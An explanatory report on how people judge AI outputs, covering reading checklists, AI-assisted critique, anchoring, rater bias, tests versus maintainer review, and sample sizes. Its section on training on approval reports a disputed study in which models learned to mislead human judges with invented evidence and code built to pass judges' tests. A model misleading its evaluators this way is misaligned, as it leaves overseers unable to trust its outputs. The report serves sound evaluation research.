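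### Checklists for lay readers

Librarians have long taught people to judge information with short checklists. The best known is the CRAAP test, which Sarah Blakeslee and colleagues at California State University, Chico, developed in 2004. Its letters stand for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose, and readers using it answer questions such as who wrote a page, when, and why.

Most of these questions don't help much in judging a model's answer. The answer is always newly written, though its information may be old. It has no author whose qualifications the reader could look up, and it is usually relevant to the question. Only the questions about accuracy would help a reader tell a right dose from a wrong one, and the reader can't answer those by studying the text more closely.

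The ROBOT test (reliability, objective, bias, owner and type), by the McGill University librarians Sandy Hervieux and Amanda Wheatley, helps people assess an AI tool or the claims made for it. It may help a library decide which chatbot to recommend, as the rubric by Caico and colleagues may, but it can't show whether a particular answer is correct.

| Checklist | Intended for | Evidence on model outputs |
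|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | Written information about medical treatments | Clinicians applied it consistently to 252 chatbot answers in the kidney study |
| CRAAP | Web pages and other sources | No known test of whether it helps lay readers catch errors |
| ROBOT | AI tools and claims about them | No known test of whether it helps lay readers catch errors |

DISCERN has the most evidence, and its designers wanted patients to be able to use it. But the kidney study used clinicians as judges and measured how much they agreed, not whether the checklist helped anyone find mistakes.

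### Looking outside the text

Professional fact-checkers take another approach. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew observed 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford University students as they judged live websites. One task was to compare articles on bullying from two medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main US professional body for children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples.

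All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but only half of the historians and a fifth of the students did. The historians and students mostly stayed on each site and studied its logo, layout and references, which any organisation can make look respectable. The fact-checkers soon opened new browser tabs to look up what others said about the two groups. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in less time, although they may also have known more about how such groups present themselves.

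A later field study, *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), tested whether ordinary students could learn the habit. Wineburg, Joel Breakstone and colleagues trained teachers in an urban American school district to give six 50-minute lessons in government classes. The 271 students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online information than 228 similar students in regular classes.

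This is good evidence that people can learn to look outside a page, although the researchers matched the classes instead of assigning students at random. The other students had ordinary lessons, not lessons in CRAAP, so the study doesn't show how much better lateral reading is than a checklist.

#### From websites to model outputs

Lateral reading needs some adjustment for a model's answer. A reader can decide whether to trust a website by finding out who is behind it, but the same company and model produce both a chatbot's right answers and its wrong ones, so knowing who made it does little to help the reader tell them apart. The reader has to look up the particular claim, such as the starting dose of a drug, in a source that the model didn't write.

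The first car experiment offers some indirect support for looking things up in outside sources. Of the people who used a search engine, 93% chose correctly, compared with 47% of those who used the model. The search engine users took an average of 3.4 minutes per choice, while the model's users took 1.6. But they were researching the question themselves, not checking an answer, so it would still be useful to run a direct test that gives everyone the same model answers, some with known errors, and asks one group to use a checklist and another to look up the main claims.

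Cited sources give readers a place to start checking an answer, but readers should open them. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed had followed links to websites that didn't exist. Others said they would skip the sources if they were in a hurry. They preferred interfaces that display the relevant excerpt beside the claim, which makes checking quicker. Readers still need to judge whether the excerpt supports the claim and whether the source is trustworthy.

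Few people will check every sentence, so it makes sense to start with the claims they would act on. In the charity's summary, these are the claims about money, dates and duties. A trustee with no legal training could also search the agreement for "repay", in case the summary left out a repayment term.

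## Does help from an AI make people better judges?

Looking up claims works only if the reader knows which ones to look up and understands what she finds. A report can be too long to check in full, code can depend on a library the reviewer has never used, and a good model's remaining mistakes can be too subtle to notice. In one experiment at OpenAI, programmers typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing a short piece of code and still found far fewer of the hidden bugs than an AI did.

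Help from an AI lets people find more errors, but it also produces false alarms and can lead people to stop judging for themselves. It seems to work best when the AI points to something the judge can check, and worst when the AI gives her a finished grade to approve.

### Four kinds of help

Suppose the charity uses a second model to help its staff check summaries. The help could take any of these forms:

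| Help | What the AI provides | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Written critique | "The summary omits the repayment condition" | Checks each criticism and looks for other faults |
| Errors marked in advance | A highlight on "30 June" | Removes false marks, adds missing ones and gives a score |
| Draft grade | 4 out of 5, with reasons | Approves or changes the grade |
| Sorting | 70 summaries passed and 30 marked as doubtful | Judges only the doubtful 30 |

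She can check a criticism or a highlight against the agreement. To check a draft grade properly, she has to judge the whole summary again. With sorting, nobody reads the 70 summaries that the AI passed.

### Written critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in short summaries. A typical critique was that a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Some summaries contained flaws that their human writers had planted to mislead the reader, and people who saw the critiques found these 50% more often.

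The people with help also seem to have found fewer flaws themselves. For every 100 flaws that people found alone, people with help reported about 150, of which roughly 100 came from the model and 50 from their own reading. Part of this drop is harmless, because nobody needs to find a flaw that is already on the list. But it could also mean that people searched less, which would matter because the models' lists were incomplete. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models had relevant knowledge that their critiques left out.

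#### People, CriticGPT and both together

OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one. The programmers were supposed to use only bugs that an AI critic had missed in at least one of three attempts. Other programmers from the same pool, with a median of five years' experience in the language, then reviewed the code. Some worked alone, and others started with a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. The researchers also used real ChatGPT bugs that a person had previously caught.

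| Reviewer | Reviews that cover all the serious problems | Reviews with invented or trivial problems |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| People with CriticGPT | Many more, about as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |
| CriticGPT alone | Many more | Most |

People therefore added little to the number of real bugs found and mainly helped by removing false ones. They often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, but seldom added their own. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that other raters preferred the assisted reviews to the unassisted ones more than 60% of the time.

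McAleese and colleagues think the people working alone did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and less because they lacked specialist knowledge or the bugs were hard. A longer list of comments is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include bugs that don't exist, so part of CriticGPT's advantage may have come from writing more comments.

In another test, OpenAI ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second rater found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who worked without critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers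 in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some of the lower ratings may also have been wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that raters sometimes made mistakes after reading critiques that described problems that didn't exist.

#### How many false alarms are worth it?

CriticGPT wasn't suitable for practical use, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, who describe a later OpenAI code reviewer. The newer system can read a whole software project and run the code. Its developers chose to miss slightly more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. They express the value of a comment roughly as

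value = chance it is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the charity's staff member takes 5 minutes to check each comment, and a false one confuses her for another 10 minutes. If a correct comment saves an hour of later work, the comments are worth reading as long as more than 21% of them are right. If a correct comment saves only 10 minutes, more than 75% must be right. A tool that finds serious errors can therefore be useful even if it raises many false alarms, but a tool that comments on style has to be right much more often because each correct comment saves less time.

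Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments. This only roughly measures how often the comments were right, since a programmer can act on a needless comment or ignore a good one. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

### Errors marked in advance

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested AI help with Error Span Annotation, in which judges highlight errors and then give a score. A tool based on GPT-4 marked possible errors in English-to-German translations. Professional translators corrected the marks and scored each passage from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the results with unaided judgements of the same translations:

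| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per passage | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two judges' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between a judge's own scores, two months apart | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The AI's help reduced the time people spent by only about 10%. The time per marked error, which Zouhar and colleagues emphasise, fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but mostly because the AI marked 1.51 errors per passage before anyone read the translation.

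When the AI marked a single error in a passage, the translators removed the mark 28% of the time.

Higher agreement is weak evidence of better judgement here, because everyone started from the same AI marks, and two people who trust the same false mark will agree. Comparing their scores with those of the specialists who had judged the same translations for WMT is a better test, because the specialists hadn't seen the AI's marks. The correlation for single passages rose slightly, from 0.24 to 0.29.

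#### Did the translators trust the marks too much?

The researchers damaged some translations and made sure the AI's marks didn't cover the damage. Translators who had AI marks highlighted the damage 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without. But they scored the damaged version lower than the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for those without. The highlighting suggests that translators with AI marks kept reading for themselves, but the second result suggests that the marks had some influence on their scores.

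The planted errors were also crude. One sentence ended with "the meeting squirrels are never", which is much easier to notice than a wrong date. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that overreliance was low, and report that translators changed the marks about as often at the end of the work as at the beginning. Their conclusion seems fair for obvious errors, but the experiment can't show how many subtle ones the translators would have missed.

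Help from a model may also lead judges to favour related models. A GPT-4 translation system came first both in the AI's marking and among the assisted judges, and the marking tool also used GPT-4. The researchers treat this as a sign of bias and suggest using different models to find errors.

#### Sending only doubtful cases to people

The AI found no errors in about 24% of passages. Zouhar and colleagues calculated what would happen if nobody read these passages and each automatically received 100 points. All but one of the comparisons between translation systems had the same result, so an organisation could save almost a quarter of its budget.

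That is good evidence for sorting when the aim is to rank systems, but much weaker evidence for letting the AI clear individual documents, because the translators marked at least one error in 12% of the passages that the AI had left unmarked. For a charity, that could mean that about one in eight of the summaries the AI leaves unmarked goes to the trustees with a fault.

### Draft grades and anchoring

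Anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, is the tendency to stay too close to the first value one sees. A judge who would have given a summary 2 out of 5 may see a draft grade of 4 and lower it only to 3, or leave it at 4 if she is in a hurry.

In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked a model judge that had graded research reports written by AI systems, but anchoring makes the result hard to interpret. Five people with research experience read ten of the reports, along with the judge's score and reasons for each of 254 criteria. They marked each score and its reasoning as "reasonable" or "unreasonable". Of their 1,270 answers, 1,238 (97.5%) were "reasonable".

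Shi and colleagues call this strong evidence that the model judge is reliable. The evidence would be stronger if the five people had graded the reports themselves before seeing the model's scores. Someone who would have given a report 6 out of 10 may still accept the model's 8 as reasonable. The model also gave written reasons for each score, which could have swayed them. Because the researchers didn't include any deliberately wrong scores, nobody knows whether the five would have noticed one.

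The five people hardly agreed on which scores were wrong. Their 32 "unreasonable" answers were spread over 29 criteria, so on at least 26 of these only one of the five objected. The study reports agreement of 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that stays high when almost every answer is the same. Kappa, calculated from the same totals, is below 0.1.

#### Is it better to grade first?

In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Laura Dietz of the University of New Hampshire argues that the obvious remedy, hiding the AI's grade until the person has given her own, only replaces one problem with another.

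Dietz objects to having people correct a model's grades because they tend to approve them. She cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. Developers often use people's corrections to improve the model judge, so if someone approves a wrong grade without much thought, the judge can learn to repeat the mistake.

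People who grade an output before seeing the AI's judgment aren't anchored by it, but they have to apply a complex rubric to a long output without help. They may overlook relevant facts, interpret the rubric in their own way or change their criteria as they go. Dietz calls this a waste of expertise and would rather have experts list the necessary facts and let a model search for them. She and her colleagues are also working on software that matches facts already on the list to each new answer, so that experts don't have to keep reading similar text.

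Having a model match an answer against a list of facts should work well when those facts settle whether the answer is good. It is less suited to catching false claims that the list doesn't cover, and a person still has to check the model's matching.

A judge can also work independently and still get help if she records a quick verdict before reading the AI's critique, then revises it if the critique is right. This takes longer than approving a grade, and some people may defend their first verdict out of pride. But the critique can't influence her first verdict, and it can still help her with whatever she missed.

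### When does a person add anything?

If an AI grades as accurately as the available people, asking them to check its grades may achieve nothing. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot by the research institute RAND that compared GPT-4.1 with human graders. Three administrative assistants with no advanced training in writing graded school pupils' essays, and three research assistants who had not studied biology beyond an introductory college course graded answers to specialist biology questions. GPT-4.1 used the same rubrics, and the researchers measured how far each grade was from the average of the experts' grades.

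| Average distance from the experts' grade, as a share of the scale | Non-experts | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| Biology answers | 13.7% | 12.2% |

These figures are adjusted for differences between graders. The gap was statistically significant for essays but not for biology. In a simpler analysis, the biology gap was 5.3 points and significant, which shows how much the result depends on three people. The AI's grades took less than a thousandth as much time and money.

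GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so the pilot is a fairly strong argument against paying non-experts to do the same grading in place of an AI. It says less about whether a person should check the AI's work, because the researchers didn't have people and the AI work together. Someone who is less accurate overall can still catch mistakes that the AI makes. For flawed outputs, what she adds is

extra catches = share of flaws the AI misses × share of those that she catches

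Suppose the AI catches 80% of flawed summaries and the charity's staff member, working alone, catches 60%. If the two miss flaws independently, she catches 60% of the 20% the AI misses, and together they catch 92%. If she overlooks the same subtle flaws as the AI, or approves whatever it approves, they catch 80% and her time is wasted. Her 60% catch rate doesn't show which case applies.

She is more likely to add something if she knows things the AI doesn't. For example, she may know that the project will probably end early, which makes the repayment condition much more important than it looks on paper. An expert can also dismiss false alarms, as the programmers did with CriticGPT's comments. A non-expert who has the same documents as the AI and less time to read them can add little beyond another opinion.

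### Measuring what the person contributes

An organisation that records only final verdicts can't tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. It can find out by recording a blind first verdict on some outputs, before the judge sees the AI's advice. Here are invented results for 40 test summaries whose correct verdicts the charity already knows:

| | AI's advice right (30 summaries) | AI's advice wrong (10 summaries) | All 40 |
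|---|---|---|---|
| Her first verdict is right | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| Her final verdict is right | 28 | 3 | 31 |

The advice raised her number of correct verdicts from 28 to 31, but she also changed three correct verdicts to incorrect ones when the advice was wrong. The AI alone would have been right about 30 summaries, so her review added only one correct verdict. The charity could then try a different kind of help, such as a critique without a grade, and see whether the middle column improves.

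Planted errors test the same thing in daily work. They should resemble real mistakes, such as a changed date, a duty given to the wrong party or a missing repayment condition. The method McAleese and colleagues used for bugs would work here too. One person plants the error, writes down what it is and checks that the AI tends to miss it. The share of planted errors that the reviewer catches is an estimate of the second term in the formula for extra catches. The test also needs summaries without errors, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. Somebody must remove the summaries with planted errors before they reach the trustees.

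Planted errors may change how people work. In the translation study, judges accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the document just after it. Seeing the AI miss something obvious seems to have made them more sceptical. That helps if they had been too trusting, but it could also make them reject good advice.

When an AI decides which outputs people see, the charity also needs someone to audit a random sample of the ones the AI passes. That person should judge them from scratch, without knowing that the AI passed them. If the reviewer audits only summaries that look suspicious, she will probably miss the same well-written errors that the AI missed. The sample also can't be tiny, because if 5% of the passed summaries are flawed, a random 20 have a 36% chance of including no flawed ones.

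## Do high ratings mean that an output is correct and useful?

Suppose the charity's staff give nearly every summary a 4 or a 5, and the trustees still sign an agreement they have misunderstood. The staff may have been too generous to summaries that read well but contained mistakes. Or the summaries may have been accurate, but the trustees skimmed them just before a meeting and missed the part about repayment. More careful marking would catch the mistakes, but it wouldn't help trustees who misread an accurate summary, because the staff weren't judging whether trustees understood the summaries.

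A high rating doesn't guarantee that an output is correct or useful. Confident wording can hide errors from judges, and what people have heard about a model affects how they rate it. Even a deserved rating may not measure what users need. For example, programmers reject many pieces of code that pass every automatic test, and patients can make poor decisions even when the model they use can produce the right answer.

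### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone with models that are now long out of date. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in several styles. A hidden instruction told them to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Online workers then answered yes-or-no questions about each output, including whether it contained factual errors. The researchers checked a sample themselves. These are the shares of outputs with factual errors, leaving out those in which the model refused the request:

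| Style | According to the workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers thought the cautious outputs had the most errors, but the researchers found twice as many in the assertive ones. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large for that. Part of that larger gap probably comes from combining several workers' answers by majority, which discards an error that only one worker noticed. But the same rule applied to every style, so it doesn't explain why workers missed more errors when the tone was confident.

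Asking workers separate questions about an answer didn't guarantee that they judged each quality separately either. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different request. The mismatch made the answer irrelevant but its facts no less true, yet the workers reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it. They seem to have formed a poor impression of the whole answer and let it affect their response to every question.

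Other workers gave overall scores from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered these scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Scores also rose with length until the outputs became repetitive. Part of this increase may be deserved, because a longer answer often contains more of what the reader wants.

### Training on approval

Companies use people's ratings to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a model to produce outputs that are predicted to get high ratings from people. If raters reward confidence, the model may learn to sound confident instead of being right.

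*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this had happened with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. The judges were experienced readers and programming students, who were paid more for correct verdicts. They had three minutes to assess an answer and ten to assess a program.

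| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

After the model was trained, judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, the judges were less accurate than random guessing. They spent at least as long on the trained model's outputs, so they hadn't become lazy. The trained model's arguments contradicted themselves less often, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests that judges wrote for them.

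In a later review, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on the cause. They found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people.

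The judges in the original study did accept more wrong outputs, regardless of what produced those outputs. The study is therefore still evidence that a polished wrong answer can mislead capable people who have little time, but it is no longer good evidence that ordinary training makes models more misleading, or of how large the effect would be in a current model.

### Expectations

People also have expectations of an output before they read it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 American online workers each used one of six GPT or Claude models. They first saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them read about the model they were about to use, a third read about a stronger model from the same family (such as GPT-5 for people using GPT-3.5), and the rest read about a weaker one.

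Before using the model, they rated it like this:

| Model described on the page | Intelligence (1–7) | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the real one | 5.46 | 4.21 |
| The real one | 5.33 | 4.05 |
| Weaker than the real one | 4.79 | 3.96 |

They then worked with the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, their ratings were closer to the model's real ability, but people who had read about a stronger model still gave higher ratings than those who had read about a weaker one. This was despite two-thirds of the first group using the weakest model in its family and two-thirds of the second group using the strongest.

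The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which GPT-5 graded with a rubric. People with better models produced better work, regardless of what they had read. The grades were noisy, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. GPT-5's grades correlated with those of human raters at only 0.30, about the same as the raters' correlation with each other.

Expectations did change how people worked on the acronym task. Those who expected a strong model sent more messages, wrote shorter ones, and submitted text closer to the model's wording. Those who expected a weak model treated the task more as a joint effort. The acronym task was the most open-ended of the three, but it always came last, so the difference may have grown with time rather than depended on the kind of task.

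Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself". Their main evidence is that changes in people's ratings were related to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it, but had no significant relation to the quality of their work. Their conclusion probably goes too far. Someone who expects excellent results and gets them has no reason to change her rating, so a weak link between quality and *changes* in ratings doesn't show that the ratings themselves are unrelated to quality. Noisy grades for the work would weaken the link further.

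Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's name from judges or measuring the judges' expectations beforehand, which is still sound advice. Arena already hides the names, though regular visitors may recognise a model by its style. A company that asks its staff to rate "the new, smarter assistant" does not protect the ratings from the staff's expectations.

### Code that passes the tests

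A rating can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Programming offers good examples, because automatic tests can determine whether code does certain things, and then someone has to decide whether to use it. In open-source projects, a maintainer makes that decision by reviewing each proposed change and either merging it into the project or asking for improvements.

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), the research organisation METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large projects. The changes it wrote passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of them for five kinds of fault and counted a change as ready to merge only if it had none. Not one was ready, including the four that had passed the tests:

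| Fault | Changes with the fault, of the four that passed |
|---|---|
| Too few tests of its own | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 |
| Broken formatting rules | 3 |
| Other poor code, such as code that is hard to maintain | 2 |
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 |

Although none of the four changes were ready, they might still have saved time. METR's staff estimated that they would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, while the original programmers had needed 1.3 hours per task. The estimates are rough, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and large projects like these have unusually strict standards.

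METR (2026) followed this with a larger and better study. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models released between 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would have merged only a third to a half as many changes as passed the tests.

METR mixed 47 human changes that the same projects had merged years earlier in with the AI changes, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would not merge about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

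Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to measure. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem, so the tests had missed real errors. Failing the tests was much more informative than passing them. When the maintainers reviewed changes that had failed, covering 27 problems, they found a valid change for only one problem.

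METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models could do, because they had one attempt, while human programmers usually get comments and revise their work. The models are also old now, so the proportions will have changed.

### Grading what the maintainer wants

One way to address the gap between tests and maintainers is to turn the maintainers' standards into criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, did this. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. They marked a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse to merge a change that failed it, and gave the other criteria weights. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

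One task was to replace every warning message in a program with a call to a new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others in the old way. Users would see the same text, so a test of what the program prints would not have caught the problem. But if a programmer later changed where the function sends its warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another, and the maintainer had made this a blocker.

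Cognition also tests its criteria. Each task's writer tries to get a passing score with deliberately bad code, then writes a good solution that differs from the expected one and checks that it passes. The writer also produces four solutions of different quality to see whether their scores differ accordingly. The charity could test its checklist the same way, by writing one summary that meets every item but would mislead the trustees, and another that is unusual but good.

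Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists elsewhere, a good change fixes both.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
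| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

Models that were about ten points apart are now nearly 28 points apart. The stricter criteria may have revealed differences that were not visible in the earlier version, but the tasks also changed, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gap comes from the criteria.

A score of 45.5% is an average that includes partial credit and many zeros, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes. Maintainers don't read each change. Software tests check most of what a program can check, and a model judge grades qualities such as readability, so the score is a prediction of what maintainers would decide. Blind reviews like METR's could test how accurate that prediction is.

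Code can be unsound even when a project has actually merged it. While preparing version 2.0, Cognition found a security flaw in code that one of the projects had already accepted.

### Right answers, wrong decisions

The clearest example of models that score well but fail to help users comes from medicine. For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what the patient should do, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. Some participants used one of three models, and a control group used any source they liked.

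| | Model alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group. Many left out details that the model needed, and some didn't act on correct suggestions. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

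The three models, including GPT-4o, are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but the problem for evaluation remains. A doctor who marked the models' own answers would have been right to give them high marks for naming conditions. However careful she was, she couldn't have found out how little the models helped, because she wasn't looking at what users typed or what they decided.

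### Would sharper criteria or expert judges solve this?

More precise criteria help when an expert can say what the old ones left out. METR's staff could easily list documentation and formatting as omissions, and the maintainers who worked with Cognition turned much subtler expectations into blockers.

Clear questions help less when the judge still has to do difficult checking. Workers in Hosking and colleagues' study were asked a clear question about factual errors and told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they still missed most of the errors in confidently worded answers. A narrower question, such as whether each date matches the source, makes judges less likely to answer from a general impression.

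Checking for errors may also make people give style less weight. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, workers marked errors and then gave an overall score. Their scores followed the errors more closely than a separate group's scores did. But the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so a general impression could have shaped both. An overall score can also reflect only those errors the judge has noticed.

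Experts notice more, but they run out of time and can overlook things. The experienced programmers in OpenAI's CriticGPT study missed many of the bugs that other programmers had planted. Expert maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. In the medical study, having experts mark the models' answers would not have addressed the main problem.

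What a rubric can do depends on the source of the trouble. These suggestions mostly follow from how each problem arises, and few studies have tested them directly:

| Problem | What a rubric can do | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Judges favour long outputs | Ask separately what is missing and what is unnecessary | Compare outputs of similar length |
| Judges trust a confident tone | Require a source for each important claim | Allow time to open the sources |
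| One impression colours every answer | Ask about facts before style | Have different people judge each |
| Judges know the model's reputation | Very little | Hide the model's name |
| The judge lacks the knowledge to see an error | Show her where to look | Use an expert, an answer key or a test that runs the code |
| Users misunderstand a correct output | Ask whether the main point is easy to find | Try it with users |

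A judge's lack of knowledge is the hardest problem to fix by rewording the rubric. If the rubric states the permitted range for a dose, the judge can check the dose against it, but an expert has already done the difficult work of determining that range.

### Checking ratings against outcomes

The most direct way to find out whether ratings mean anything is to compare them with what happens later. For the charity's summaries, this could work as follows:

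1. Choose an outcome that matters and depends mainly on the summary. A volunteer could read only the summary and then answer five questions about what the charity must do.
2. Have staff rate the summaries before anyone knows the outcome.
3. Measure the outcome for summaries with low ratings as well as high ones. The person who marks the volunteers' answers shouldn't know the ratings.
4. Compare how often each group of summaries succeeded.

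Here are invented results for 60 summaries, each read by a different volunteer. Staff had also answered one checklist question about each summary:

| Staff's judgement | Summaries | Volunteer answered all five questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 5 | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Rated 4 | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Rated 3 or lower | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| Gives every repayment condition: yes | 30 | 25 (83%) |
| Gives every repayment condition: no | 30 | 11 (37%) |

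The overall ratings hardly predict whether a reader will understand the agreement, but the single yes-or-no question predicts it well. One reason is that the volunteers' questions covered repayment. This is fine if repayment is what trustees most need to understand, but it shows that the evaluation depends heavily on choosing the right questions.

Organisations often skip the third step because they normally use only the outputs their judges approved. If the charity had tested only the summaries rated 4 or 5, it would not have learned that 11 of the 20 low-rated ones worked well. When using a rejected output could hurt someone, invented cases are a safe substitute, as in the medical study.

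The outcome should also depend mostly on the output. Whether the charity keeps its grant matters more than a quiz score, but it also depends on the project, the funder and luck, so even excellent ratings would predict it poorly. Quiz scores are noisy too. The charity could allow for that by including some summaries written by a lawyer, much as METR used human-written changes. If volunteers make a mistake on a quarter of the lawyer's summaries, a success rate of 75% is about the best to expect from a model's.

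A comparison group can show whether the output helps at all. Volunteers might do just as well by reading the agreement themselves, which the ratings can't show. In 2025, METR reported that experienced open-source programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools available early that year, even though the best models could then solve 40% to 52% of the problems in a popular coding test. Models have improved enormously since, but a test score alone still can't show how much time they save.

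The charity should repeat the comparison after any change that relied on the ratings. Suppose it tries ten sets of instructions for the model and keeps the one whose summaries get the highest marks. Those summaries may be the clearest, or they may just appeal most to its staff. The charity could find out by testing a new batch of summaries with a new group of volunteers.

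## How many judges and outputs does a trustworthy result need?

Researchers who ask people to judge outputs typically use about three judges and fewer than 200 outputs. That is enough to show that one model is much better than another, but usually not enough to detect a small difference. Adding judges makes the average score for each output steadier, and adding outputs makes a comparison between models more certain, but neither corrects a mistake that all the judges make.

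### What researchers usually do

For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long outputs, such as summaries, stories and chatbot replies. No single format dominated, and some papers used more than one:

| What judges did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Answered a yes-or-no question | 26% |
| Compared two outputs | 22% |
| Chose a point on a labelled scale, such as "poor" to "excellent" | 22% |
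| Gave a number | 21% |
| Chose a category | 13% |
| Ranked outputs | 3% |

Among papers that gave the figures, the medians were three judges and 170 outputs. The number of outputs ranged from 10 to 23,040. No paper justified its number with a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many outputs a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Only 46% of the papers reported how well the judges agreed, and even among papers with more than one judge, only 51% did. About 10% gave a margin of error or a similar statistic.

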